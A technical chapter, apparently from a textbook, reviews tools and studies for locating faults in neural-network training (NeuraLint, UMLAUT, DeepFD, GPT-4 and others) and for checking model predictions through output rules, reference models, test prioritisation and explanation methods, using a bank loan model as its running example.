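A failed test shows that a model is defective, but not what to repair. If the bank trains a neural network on its loan data and the network is right only half the time, the learning rate may be too high, the loss function may be unsuitable, or training may have stopped too soon. Researchers have built tools to identify the fault. Some apply fixed rules to the code or the training log, and others are classifiers trained on runs with planted faults. More recently, researchers have given the program to a language model and asked it to find the fault.

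Published scores for these tools vary widely, partly because of how researchers tested them. In several experiments, a tool that always gave the same answer would have scored well.

### Rules for code and training logs

NeuraLint checks a program without running it. It turns the code into a graph of layers, loss function and optimiser, then applies 23 rules. Five cover wrong parameters or structure, four mismatched array shapes, five misuse of the library, and nine inefficient designs. One rule forbids giving all the starting weights the same value, a fault visible in a single line of code. With equal weights, the neurons in a layer compute the same output and get the same gradient, so they stay identical and the layer can do no more than a single neuron.

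UMLAUT has ten rules, some for the code and some for the training run. For example, it warns if the training data contains NaN or has not been normalised, or if validation accuracy is above 95% after the third epoch, which can be a sign of leakage.

DeepDiagnosis monitors training for ten symptoms, such as a loss that doesn't fall or weights that don't change. It often stops the run at the first symptom and suggests a repair. AutoTrainer looks for five symptoms: vanishing gradients, exploding gradients, ReLU neurons stuck at zero, a loss that swings up and down, and slow progress. It then tries a list of repairs in a fixed order, training a little further after each one to check whether the symptom is gone.

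These tools did well in their developers' own tests. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) reports that NeuraLint found 70.5% of the faults in 34 programs without a false alarm, and that AutoTrainer repaired 309 of the 316 problems it detected.

*DeepFD* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how fixed rules can go wrong. A developer had asked on Stack Overflow about a small network that should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Its accuracy was stuck at about 50% because its learning rate and loss function were unsuitable and it was trained for too few epochs. AutoTrainer found nothing in ten runs, since none of the five symptoms it checks for appeared. UMLAUT gave five messages, but only its warning that the learning rate was high was correct.

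Two of UMLAUT's other messages came from its assumption that the last layer should use softmax, a function that scales a layer's outputs to add up to 1. Softmax suits a network with one output for each class. The network in the example has a single output, so softmax would turn it into 1 for every input. If the bank followed the same advice for a network that outputs one default probability, the model would give every applicant a default probability of 1.

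### A classifier trained on planted faults

Cao and colleagues argue that nobody can choose thresholds by hand that suit every program. Their tool, DeepFD, learns the connection between symptoms and faults from examples. They built it in four steps:

1. They took 233 working networks and made 4,460 altered copies, each with up to five kinds of fault: an unsuitable loss function, optimiser or activation function, a bad learning rate, or too few epochs. The faults were large. For example, they set the learning rate to at least 1 or at most 10⁻¹⁰.
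2. They trained the networks repeatedly and counted a copy as faulty only if its accuracy was clearly worse than the original's.
3. They recorded 20 quantities during training, such as the loss and the number of times it rose. Eight statistics for each quantity, including its average and variance, gave 160 features per run.
4. They trained three standard classifiers to predict the planted faults from these features. DeepFD reports every fault that any of the three predicts, which raises recall but lowers precision.

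The researchers then tried DeepFD on 52 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub. It named at least one correct fault in 27 of them, compared with 14 for UMLAUT. UMLAUT raised an alarm for 50 programs and DeepFD for 47, but UMLAUT's higher count is weak evidence of its ability to detect faults, because all the programs were faulty and a rule that always raises an alarm would have scored 52.

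### An independent comparison

Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, tested four of these tools on 22 faulty programs. They left out AutoTrainer because it is meant to repair a model rather than identify the fault. They took real faults from DeepFD's own benchmark but could reliably reproduce only 9 of its 58. In some of the other programs, the supposed fault made no difference or the repair did not help. They added 13 programs that classify handwritten digits, small photos or news stories, each with one planted fault.

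In this comparison, recall is the share of a program's faults that a tool reported, and precision is the share of its reported faults that were correct. The table gives averages over the 22 programs. For the "corrected" scores, a repair that works as well as the known one also counts as correct.

| Method | Recall | Corrected recall | Precision | Corrected precision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
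| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 278 seconds |
| NeuraLint | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 9 seconds |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 41 seconds |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 14 seconds |
| Always name the same five faults | 0.74 | – | 0.25 | – | None |

DeepFD is slow because it trains each program 20 times. The paper's abstract gives its corrected precision as 0.41, but the results for individual programs average 0.37.

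The last row is a baseline calculated from the study's list of faults. It always reports the five kinds that DeepFD can detect. Before correction, it has better recall and precision than any of the tools. It would not help a developer, since its output never changes, but a useful tool should beat it. DeepFD usually reported between one and four of the five kinds. Picking the same number at random would have given an average recall of about 0.37, so DeepFD's recall of 0.31 is no evidence that it identified the faults.

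The scores also overstate how well UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis perform, because Humbatova and colleagues left out misleading suggestions to change the last layer to softmax. UMLAUT made this suggestion in 20 of the 22 programs, and in 73% of those cases the layer already used softmax. DeepDiagnosis made it in 15 programs, and in 67% of those the layer already used softmax. A developer would therefore see more false alarms than the table shows.

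### Accepting more than one repair

The corrected scores address a problem with the original scoring, which gave tools no credit for workable fixes missing from the answer key. Suppose a network learns too slowly because its learning rate is too low. The answer key lists raising the rate, but switching to a different optimiser might work just as well.

To find other repairs, Humbatova and colleagues started with the faulty program and changed one setting at a time. They trained each version ten times and kept the best five that were no worse than the version they came from. They then changed those versions in the same way, repeating the process for up to 48 hours per program. Any version that did at least as well as the known repair counted as an alternative. They found an average of 69 alternatives per planted fault and 28 per real fault, but none for four of the programs.

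The researchers then scored each tool by its highest recall against any accepted repair. DeepFD's recall doubled, but this scoring favours tools that name many faults, because a long list is more likely to match one of dozens of accepted repairs. One digit program had 291 of them. The study does not report how much a random list would have gained from the same scoring, so it is hard to tell how much of DeepFD's improvement reflects good advice.

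An alternative repair may also compensate for the original fault without removing it, because the search accepted any change that restored average performance on the test data. The same problem occurs in a more severe form when the bank's developers cut the learning rate instead of scaling the incomes.

### Showing the program to GPT-4

In a follow-up, *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) gave the same 22 programs to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The prompt contained a description of the task, the code and a general hint that the design or settings might be wrong. They repeated each prompt ten times, and one of the researchers matched the answers to fault types by hand.

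GPT-4 had a recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.39, or 0.91 and 0.46 with alternative repairs, and took about 15 seconds per program. These figures are mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and much stronger models have replaced it. Even at the time, a general language model with a basic prompt could beat tools that researchers had designed for this task.

The constant answer is a harder baseline to beat, particularly for the real faults. These are the scores before correction:

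| | GPT-4 recall | GPT-4 precision | Same five faults: recall | Same five faults: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 planted faults | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 9 real programs | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

GPT-4 was clearly better on the planted faults. These were in well-known kinds of program, and GPT-4 had probably seen many like them, so an odd setting would stand out. On the real programs, it did no better than it would have by naming the five common faults every time. It may have had an unfair advantage there, because the questions and their answers were public on Stack Overflow before GPT-4 was trained. One real program's only fault was a wrong learning rate, which GPT-4 named in one of its ten attempts. In another attempt, it got stuck in a loop and produced 191 answers before it reached the length limit.

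### Random search as a repair tool

Kim and colleagues also tested tools that repair programs, this time on 30 faults. They measured each repair by the share of the lost performance it recovered. If a faulty model is 60% accurate and the known repair brings it to 80%, a tool's repair that brings it to 71% scores 0.55.

The baseline was random search, which tries random combinations of settings and keeps the one that works best on part of the test data. It could run for as long as 20 training runs of the faulty program. Its median score was 0.55, compared with 0.18 for AutoTrainer. Two advanced search methods, HEBO and BOHB, scored 0.55 and 0.45, and GPT-4 scored 1.0.

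AutoTrainer still did best on some faults. On one digit-recognition program it raised accuracy from 11% to 99%, while random search reached only 43%. But on one news-classification program it lowered accuracy from 28% to 12%. It works well when its list includes the symptom and one of its repairs happens to suit the program.

Random search improves a model without explaining what was wrong. The successful repairs by random search, HEBO and BOHB typically changed 80% to 90% of the settings, so a developer could not tell which changes mattered. On one program whose faults included wrong preprocessing, the known repair brought accuracy to 99%, but every tool left it between 10% and 13%. This is probably because the search methods and GPT-4 could change only settings such as the learning rate and the number of layers, not the preprocessing.

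### Classifiers that recognise the program

A classifier such as DeepFD has to work on programs outside its training data. Jahan tested this with DynFault, a collection of 5,542 training runs with planted faults, made from 38 Stack Overflow programs. In the main experiment, a simple classifier used averages and trends from the first five epochs to predict whether a fault was in the layers, the loss function, the optimiser or the general settings, such as the learning rate.

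Jahan split the runs into training and test sets in two ways. A random split put runs of the same program in both sets. A split by program kept all runs of each program in the same set, so the classifier was tested on unseen programs. Jahan measured balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls for the four fault types, for which guessing would score 0.25. The classifier scored 0.469 with the random split and 0.279 on unseen programs. The 95% confidence interval for unseen programs, 0.232 to 0.319, includes 0.25, so the classifier may have done no better than chance.

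A random split causes the same kind of leakage as putting some of a borrower's loans in the training set and the rest in the test set. If most of the training runs from one program have faulty layers, the classifier can recognise the program and answer "layers". Jahan used four controls to find out whether this was happening:

- **Naming the program.** A classifier trained to name the program instead of the fault was right 62% of the time. Guessing among 38 programs would be right 2.6% of the time.
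- **Shuffling the labels.** Jahan shuffled the fault labels among the runs of each program, so that the labels said nothing about an individual run. In a version of the task with six fault types, accuracy with the random split fell only from 0.47 to 0.41, still far above the chance level of 0.17.
- **Removing differences between programs.** Jahan rescaled each program's features to the same average and spread. Accuracy at naming the program fell from 62% to 10%, and accuracy at naming the fault with the random split fell from 0.468 to 0.325. On unseen programs it hardly changed, from 0.178 to 0.158.
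- **Comparing the features directly.** A statistical measure of distance between sets of data found large differences between most pairs of programs, even when it used only loss and accuracy.

The test with shuffled labels gives the most convincing evidence, because the classifier kept most of its apparent skill when there was nothing left to learn about individual faults. The rescaling test suggests that recognising the program did not help the classifier on new programs.

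More powerful classifiers had a larger gap between their scores on the random split and on unseen programs. Jahan ran random forests, a kind of tree ensemble, on the features of DeepFD and a related tool, DEFault. Both forests scored above 0.65 with the random split and about 0.32 on unseen programs. A team could still use such a classifier on later runs of a program it was trained on, but a high score from a random split does not show how well it will perform on a new program.

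### Which measurements carry over

Recording more about a training run can make this problem worse. In another experiment, Jahan trained classifiers to spot runs in which training and validation accuracy differed by at least 10 percentage points. The table gives the AUC, the same ranking measure as for the prostate-cancer models:

| Measurements | Random split | Unseen programs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and accuracy | 0.874 | 0.858 |
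| Loss, accuracy, gradients, activations, learning rate and hardware use | 0.897 | 0.612 |

The extra measurements improved results slightly on familiar programs but worsened them on new ones. On a smaller set of programs, they raised the AUC from 0.899 to 0.971 with the random split but lowered it from 0.826 to 0.782 on unseen programs. The size of the loss is uncertain because the confidence interval for 0.612 runs from 0.371 to 0.846. The typical size of a layer's outputs varies between programs, so it can identify a program. Jahan found that removing these activation statistics restored more of the AUC on unseen programs than removing any other group of extra measurements.

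For this particular symptom, a developer does not need a classifier, because the one-line rule for the accuracy gap already finds it.

Curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights change, carried over better. Suppose the loss for a single weight *w* is 5*w*², so the gradient is 10*w* and the curvature is 10. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step takes the weight from 1 to 0.5, closer to the best value of 0. With a learning rate of 0.3, the weight goes from 1 to −2, then to 4, then to −8, and the loss explodes. Here, training explodes whenever the learning rate times the curvature is more than 2. A real network has a curvature for every pair of weights, far too many to store, but a program can measure the curvature in one direction with about as much computation as an extra gradient calculation.

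Jahan counted a run as exploding if its loss ever went above one million. On unseen programs, adding curvature to the other measurements from the first epoch raised the AUC for detecting such runs from 0.918 to 0.977. At one setting, the classifier with curvature caught 96% of explosions, and 90% of its alarms were correct.

A simple threshold does even better. Of the 219 runs that exploded, 211 passed the loss limit of one million in the first epoch. Stopping runs that pass this limit in the first epoch would catch 96% of the explosions and, by definition, never raise a false alarm. Curvature would be more useful if a team measured it before the first epoch ended, in time to prevent the explosion.

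Jahan also tried a stopping rule based on curvature alone. An algorithm sorted runs into seven groups by their curvature and similar measurements in the first epoch. All 121 runs in the group with the highest curvature exploded, so the rule was to stop any run in that group. This caught 68% of the 179 explosions among runs with curvature data, with no false alarms. Jahan then tested the rule on each program using groups formed without that program's runs, and it caught only 10 of the 179 explosions (5.6%), again with no false alarms. The extreme curvature came from just a few programs, and the rule worked poorly when their runs were left out of the grouping.

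### Adding correct runs

Every run in DynFault had a planted fault, so the collection cannot be used to measure how often a tool raises a false alarm. AutoTrainer's rules found a symptom in 94.2% of the runs, and DeepDiagnosis's rules found one in all of them. Both sets of rules responded alike to every type of fault, so their alarms did not help identify the type.

*Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) presents a larger collection that includes 4,382 correct runs as well as 9,845 faulty ones, from 59 Stack Overflow programs. Jahan trained a random forest on some of the programs and tested it on others. Its F1 score was 0.825, compared with 0.818 for a rule that calls every run faulty.

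The random forest did better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 0.568 compared with 0.5. But its two scores imply that it flagged about 96% of the faulty runs and about 82% of the correct ones. If 1% of training runs were faulty, only about 1.2% of the flagged runs would be faulty, hardly better than picking runs at random. Logistic regression, a simpler classifier, raised fewer false alarms but missed more faults. Its scores imply that it flagged about 63% of the faulty runs and 43% of the correct ones.

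The random forest identified some types of fault much better than others. On faulty runs, its F1 score was 0.70 for faults in the starting weights, 0.08 for faults in the optimiser and zero for faults in the activation function. The typical loss curves for faulty layers, optimisers and regularisation (methods that limit overfitting) were close to those of correct runs, so a threshold on the loss would also miss these faults. The results may not apply to industrial projects, because Jahan took the programs from a help forum and included no transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

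### Checking the code against the data

A tool can detect some faults before training, but only if it checks both the code and the data. The missing scaling in the loan model is one such fault, because the code alone does not show whether the incomes in the file were already scaled.

Meijer, Sandahl and Varró (2026), in *Data-aware Static Analysis*, describe a tool that makes this comparison. It has 189 rules about how programs should use 52 library functions. One rule applies to a common setting of the support vector machine, a type of model that is sensitive to scale, and allows at most a tenfold difference in size between the columns of its training data. The tool applies a rule in three steps:

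1. It finds the line that trains the model and traces the training data back through the program to the original file.
2. It loads a sample of the file and measures what the rule requires, such as the size of each column.
3. It allows for any preprocessing between the file and the model. For example, it knows that a standard scaling function gives every column an average of zero, so it does not have to run that function.

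The bank's model uses incomes of around 50,000 and missed-payment counts of up to 5. The incomes are at least 10,000 times larger, so an equivalent rule would raise an alarm before training began.

Meijer and colleagues tried the tool on 21 public data-science programs and found faults in five. The tool raised 17 alarms, 10 about the models' settings and 7 that depended on the data. The researchers checked those seven and judged five to be correct. In the other two, the tool wrongly flagged a step for filling in missing values as unnecessary, because the sample it used happened to contain none of the full dataset's rare missing values. Reading the whole file would have avoided both mistakes. All seven data-dependent alarms came from a single program, so the test shows that the method can work but gives little idea of its usual precision.

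### Language-model agents

*DeepFix* (Seydou and Sharma, 2026) combines fixed rules with language models. It first runs up to 80 standard checks on the data and the model for problems such as duplicate rows, leakage between training and test sets, and overfitting. Three language-model agents then read the results, and a fourth combines their findings into a ranked list of likely causes and repairs.

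In one industrial project, the tool examined a model that estimates food waste from photos. It reported that 75% of the labels in the test set did not occur in the training set, and that the two sets differed greatly in brightness and colour. It advised the team to split the data again and to take all the photos in a standard way. The fixed checks had already found the symptoms, and the agents connected and explained them. Seydou and Sharma have not yet compared the agents' reasoning with fixed rules, but they plan to. They also warn that language models can invent causes, so a person still has to check the report.

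*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models can repair whole projects with many files. One agent planted bugs in 22 working machine-learning projects, and a separate procedure identified which bugs reduced performance. The model under test received the faulty project and could run any command, but had no list of the bugs and no correct copy. The evaluation included a code review and a measure of how much performance recovered.

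Each project came in four versions, with roughly 1, 5, 10 and 50 bugs. The highest success rate among 14 models fell from 95% on the easiest versions to 9% on the hardest, which would be 21 and 2 of the 22 projects. The rate could fall this far even if each bug were no harder to find. If a full repair requires fixing every bug, a model with an independent 95% chance of fixing each one would fix all 50 about 8% of the time. The results for the easiest versions are therefore more relevant to a team that has made only one or two mistakes.

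Training on planted bugs did help a small language model fix problems in other projects. Wu and colleagues trained it on bugs in 200 projects, and its success rate on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from ordinary software, rose from 24% to 33%. DynFault's classifiers used only numbers from training runs, which made the program easy to recognise. To repair code, a language model has to find the faulty line and replace it, so recognising the project is not enough.

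Every project in the four versions had at least one bug, so the success rates do not measure how often a model would try to fix code that was already correct. A developer can limit this risk by asking the agent for one change at a time and retraining with and without it. Because results vary between training runs, confirming a small difference takes several runs with the change and several without it.

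### When fixed rules are worth their false alarms

Fixed rules work best when the right answer does not depend on the program. Equal starting weights are wrong in almost any network, and a loss above one million is a problem in almost any training run. TrainCheck's rules worked for the same reason: a reset should always clear the gradients. Rules can also compare two things that should match. Morovati and colleagues built a rule-based tool that covers the whole process from data to release. In its evaluation, the tool identified every case in which training and release used mismatched versions of a library.

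Fixed rules do badly when the right setting depends on the task. A learning rate of 0.05 is too high for one network and fine for another, and only some networks need softmax in the last layer. A language model can take the purpose of the program into account, which probably explains much of its advantage over fixed rules. When neither gives a clear answer, the developer can change the suspected setting and train again.

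False alarms become more likely as a tool gains rules. If a tool has 23 rules and each has an independent 2% chance of raising a false alarm on a sound program, 37% of sound programs will get at least one. That rate may be acceptable for a tool that takes nine seconds, as long as the developer can dismiss each alarm by looking at a line of code. It is too high if every alarm stops a training run that has taken weeks of work.

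A team can measure how often each rule raises a false alarm by running the tool on programs the team already trusts. Rules that never raise an alarm on these programs, such as a ban on equal starting weights, can stop a run automatically. Rules that often do, such as UMLAUT's advice about softmax, should only produce a suggestion, if the team keeps them at all.

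## Simple rules and reference models as checks on predictions

A tester can look for defects in a finished model's answers without knowing how training went. There is usually no full list of the right answers to compare them with. Two easy substitutes are a rule that every answer should satisfy and a much simpler model that answers the same questions.

### Rules for outputs

Output rules (or output assertions) catch strange answers to ordinary forms, which limits on inputs would let through. Some rules apply to a single answer; for example, a predicted house price cannot be negative. Others compare related answers. Suppose the bank predicts the probability that an applicant will default within one year and within five. Everyone who defaults within one year also defaults within five, so the one-year probability cannot be higher than the five-year one. If an applicant gets 0.15 for one year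 and 0.11 for five, at least one prediction is wrong, although the rule doesn't show which.

Rules can also cover size and shape. Naik, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?*, show a street photo in which a leading network drew a box across the frame and labelled it "car". Anyone can see that cars don't have this shape, but writing such rules by hand for every kind of object would take far too long. Their program, SQRL, infers rules from the training data:

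1. A person chooses a general form, such as "if the object is a car, this measurement lies between *a* and *b*".
2. The program fills in every combination of object and measurement.
3. For each combination, it finds the interval that contains 98% of the training examples.
4. If there is a validation set, it calculates the interval again there, and drops the rule if the two intervals don't match closely.

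This method recovered the accepted range of the Glasgow Coma Score, a scale of consciousness, from hospital records. A doctor could have written that rule from memory, but few people could give the normal range of widths for a car in a photo.

For street photos, the program produced 252 rules about seven kinds of object. One relates the size of a box labelled "person" to the position of its lower edge, since people close to the camera look larger and their feet appear lower in the picture. Ninety-two percent of the predictions that broke this rule were errors. The detector dates from 2021, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. Naik and colleagues also presented the rule as an example of those most closely associated with errors, so a typical rule was probably less precise.

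The method inevitably produces false alarms, because 2% of the training examples break each rule. Each kind of object has 36 rules, so the false alarms add up, as they do with rules for training code. A developer therefore can't treat every violation as an error.

In another experiment, Naik and colleagues adjusted models during use so that they broke fewer rules. For a model that fills gaps in hospital records, violations fell by 69% and the average squared error by about a third. For a model that predicts heart disease, violations fell by 38%, but its AUC rose only from 80.10% to 80.12%. The heart-disease rules applied to batches of 4,096 patients, and breaking them apparently had little to do with how well the model ranked individual patients.

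Inferred rules also copy any mistakes in the data. A program could infer from the bank's premature labels that online applicants almost never default. A corrected model would then fail the check, while the defective one would pass.

### Comparing the model with a simpler one

A reference model is a very simple model that does the same job as the one under test. A bank testing a loan model, for example, could use a formula based only on income, debts and missed payments. The bank trains the formula on the same data as the loan model, runs both on the same applicants, and sorts the applicants by how much the two predictions differ. A loan officer then reads the cases with the largest differences.

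Three invented applicants show what the officer might find:

| Applicant | Default probability, simple model | Default probability, complex model | What the officer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 240,000, five missed payments | 0.45 | 0.04 | The complex model almost ignores missed payments |
| Income 90,000, no missed payments, job ends next month | 0.05 | 0.40 | The simple model doesn't use the job's end date |
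| Online applicant with an ordinary income | 0.01 | 0.01 | Both models learned from premature labels |

The first two applicants would appear near the top of the list. The complex model is wrong about one and the simple model is wrong about the other, so the size of the disagreement doesn't show which model is right. The third applicant would be at the bottom, although both models are wrong about that applicant.

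With labelled rows, the bank can calculate how useful the list of disagreements is. Suppose that on 10,000 applicants the complex model makes 90% of its yes-or-no decisions correctly, the simple model makes 88% correctly, and they disagree on 600. Exactly one model is right in each disagreement, and the complex model makes 200 more correct decisions overall, so it must be right on 400 of the 600 and wrong on 200. It is therefore wrong on a third of the list, compared with a tenth of all applicants. But the list omits 800 of the complex model's 1,000 errors, because the simple model is wrong on those applicants too.

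The officer should also look for what the disputed cases have in common. If most of the 200 errors involve well-paid applicants with several missed payments, a single fault probably caused them. Different reference models expose different faults. For example, a formula that ignored missed payments would not have flagged the first applicant.

### Disagreement between language models

A simple formula that uses a few columns of data cannot check a translated computer program or a summary of a contract, so developers often compare one language model's answers with another's. If two models give conflicting answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, so the case is worth checking.

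In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), three language models from different companies labelled 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The models were less accurate on utterances where they disagreed more. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since at least two models must be wrong if all three give different labels. The result still helps a team decide which cases to send to an expert. Models from different companies also varied much more in their answers than models from the same company.

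Agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is right, because models can make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models to judge whether claims were true. If the two models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

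*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two models each wrongly accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 1% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, both accept 4.2%. Replacing one model with a less similar one, which lowers the correlation to 0.26, reduces this to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each model's error rate reduces it to 2.0%, so in this example the gain in accuracy helps more than the gain in variety.

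Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models using five datasets. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims on average. In the worst cases, 37% of the claims that both accepted were false.

They also tried probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal values and predict whether a claim is true. Probes lowered the average to 9.1% because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but had little effect on shared errors. With one type of probe, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another, mixing families raised the share from 8.4% to 8.9%. A second company's model may therefore produce more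 disagreements worth checking and still share many of the first one's mistakes.

A contradiction rule can reveal some shared mistakes without labels. The tester asks a model, in separate questions, to judge two opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. In the paper's example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs. In 6 of those, both models also accept the true claim, so the rule proves that there are at least 6 shared errors. The rule misses the other 4 because at least one model rejects the true claim, which makes its answers consistent. In the experiments, the rule revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset.

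When a model's answer can be run, running it is a better test than asking another model's opinion. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, used language models to translate code from one database system to another. They compared 216 translated units with the original database and could show that 108 were correct. They also found that a language-model judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when asked again, even at temperature zero, so some disagreements come from instability in a single model.

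### Choosing which inputs to check first

If the bank can investigate only 500 of 10,000 new cases, it should start with those the model is most likely to have got wrong. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to rank the cases. Neuron coverage is adapted from software testing, where developers measure how much of a program's code a test runs. It prioritizes inputs that activate many of a network's neurons, or neurons that earlier tests did not activate. Surprise methods compare the network's internal values for a new input with those for the training data. The simplest method uses only the output and ranks inputs by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the predicted class.

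Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared 39 methods on four datasets. Because results can depend on the random seed, they repeated the experiments with 100 separately trained models. They scored each ranking by the average percentage of faults detected:

APFD = 1 − (sum of the errors' positions in the list) / (*NM*) + 1/(2*N*),

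where *N* is the number of inputs and *M* the number of errors. If a list of ten inputs has errors in positions 1 and 3, the score is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20, or 85%. A random order averages about 50%. These are some of the results on ordinary test data:

| Ranking method | Digits | Clothing | Small photos | Film reviews | Time for digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (one version) | 38.6% | 41.3% | 48.6% | 26.5% | 11 seconds |
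| Distance-based surprise | 92.5% | 76.7% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 1,060 seconds |
| DeepGini | 98.2% | 86.4% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 1 second |
| Probability of the predicted class | 98.2% | 86.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 1 second |

Other versions of neuron coverage did better than the one in the table, but none of the eight the paper lists scored above 60.1% on any of these test sets. The score for small photos looks low partly because the models got about 31% of them wrong. With that many errors, some have to come well down the list, so even a perfect ranking would score only about 85%.

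DeepGini, the method whose results Weiss and Tonella set out to replicate, scores an input as 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. They confirmed its inventors' finding that it beat coverage and surprise, but it did no better than the probability of the predicted class. For a model with two classes, such as a yes-or-no loan model, the two methods rank inputs identically. If *p* is the probability of the predicted class, DeepGini's score is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which falls as *p* rises from 0.5 to 1, just as 1 − *p* does.

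A larger comparison, *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), similarly found that most recent methods had no consistent advantage over simple confidence scores, although many of them need more information and computation. It covered six datasets, each in three conditions: ordinary data, corrupted data, and a mixture of ordinary inputs and inputs altered to fool the model. Li and colleagues' own method, DuFP, was the exception, scoring best in 14 of the 18 settings and second in the other four.

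DuFP finds the training examples whose internal values are closest to those of the new input. It then combines two scores. The first is high if the input is almost as close to another class as to the predicted one. The second is high if the input is far from all the training examples of the predicted class, so it can catch an odd input that the model classifies with high confidence.

DuFP's average score beat that of ranking by the probability of the predicted class by 2.4 percentage points on ordinary data, 1.5 on corrupted data and 6.7 on data with altered inputs. On three of the four image datasets with altered inputs, the simple ranking did no better than a random order. DuFP therefore seems worth the extra work for a team that expects attackers. For other teams the gain is small, and the method requires access to the training data and the network's internal values.

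Ranking predictions by confidence fails to catch confident mistakes, such as those caused by the bank's premature labels. Language models can make such mistakes when a document gives a word a special meaning. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Flash 456 questions about words without supplying their local definitions. Three measures of confidence, including disagreement across ten repeated answers, gave AUCs of about 0.62 for separating wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance. For common words with a new meaning, where the model could confidently answer with the familiar one, the AUCs were between 0.46 and 0.56.

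### Finding the groups where a model fails

Once the bank has labels, it can look for groups of applicants with unusually many errors. The simplest method is to calculate the error rate for each value of each feature, such as being self-employed or under 25, and then for pairs of features. Automatic subgroup discovery searches more widely. For tables, it may try combinations of many conditions. Photos have no ready-made columns, so it may group images that produce similar internal values in a model and leave a person to work out what each group has in common.

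A wider search also finds more groups that look bad by chance. Suppose the bank searches 1,125 pairs of bands, as in the count of rare combinations, and each pair contains 50 applicants and has a true error rate of 10%. About 28 pairs would still show an error rate of 20% or more. A developer who looked only at the worst ten would see ten apparent problems, even though the model's true error rate is the same for every pair.

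To guard against this, developers can search one half of the labelled data for groups with high error rates, then measure those groups' error rates in the other half. They can also shuffle the errors among the applicants and repeat the search, much as D'Amour and colleagues shuffled skin types. An elaborate search is worth running if its groups still have high error rates in the second half and the naive method missed them, regardless of how many groups it reports.

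Rules can also help with the search. Naik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a model's errors from the rules each prediction broke. The rules with the largest weights describe, in readable terms, the kinds of prediction that tend to be wrong. Naik and colleagues found the rule with the 92% figure this way.

### Explanations and spurious cues

A spurious cue is a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Developers often look for such cues with explanation methods, which for images typically produce a heat map of the pixels that influenced the prediction. If the map highlights the tag, the model may be using it.

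Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether three types of explanation, including heat maps, could reveal a model's reliance on spurious cues. They found the explanations ineffective when the user didn't know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some heat-map methods also highlighted cues that the model did not use.

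In one experiment in Adebayo's thesis, models estimated a child's stage of development from X-rays of the hand, and the researchers added a hospital tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty. To check whether a model relied on the tag, they pasted it onto other X-rays and counted how many predictions changed to "pre-puberty". They classed a model as faulty if more than 85% changed and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

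They then measured how closely each heat map matched an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Identical images score 1, and unrelated images score close to 0. The four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the faulty model, so their heat maps highlighted the tag. But on tagged images they also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for the normal model, which ignored the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that a sound model was faulty.

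Adebayo concludes that heat maps give no useful warning when the cue is unknown, but the figures are less clear. On X-rays without a tag, three of the four methods produced maps for the faulty and normal models that were only weakly similar, with scores of 0.35 to 0.39. Developers would find this difference hard to use, because they usually have one model and no sound copy to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues.

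A more basic problem with the fourth method, guided backpropagation, is that its heat maps hardly changed when Adebayo replaced the weights in the upper layers of a trained network with random numbers. A map that looks the same whether or not the network works cannot explain much about how the network makes its decisions. This may be why the method had both the best score for finding the tag and the worst for false alarms.

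A simpler test is to paste the tag onto an X-ray and see whether the prediction changes, and this also works for a blurred background. It needs only two predictions per image, but it can't be fairly compared with the other methods in this experiment because the researchers used it to decide which models were faulty. The developer also has to suspect the tag first. Measuring accuracy by group requires less foresight. If the team tests the model on X-rays from a second hospital, younger children without the tag will have an unusually high error rate, even if nobody has thought about tags. The original test set would not show this if every young child's X-ray in it had the tag.

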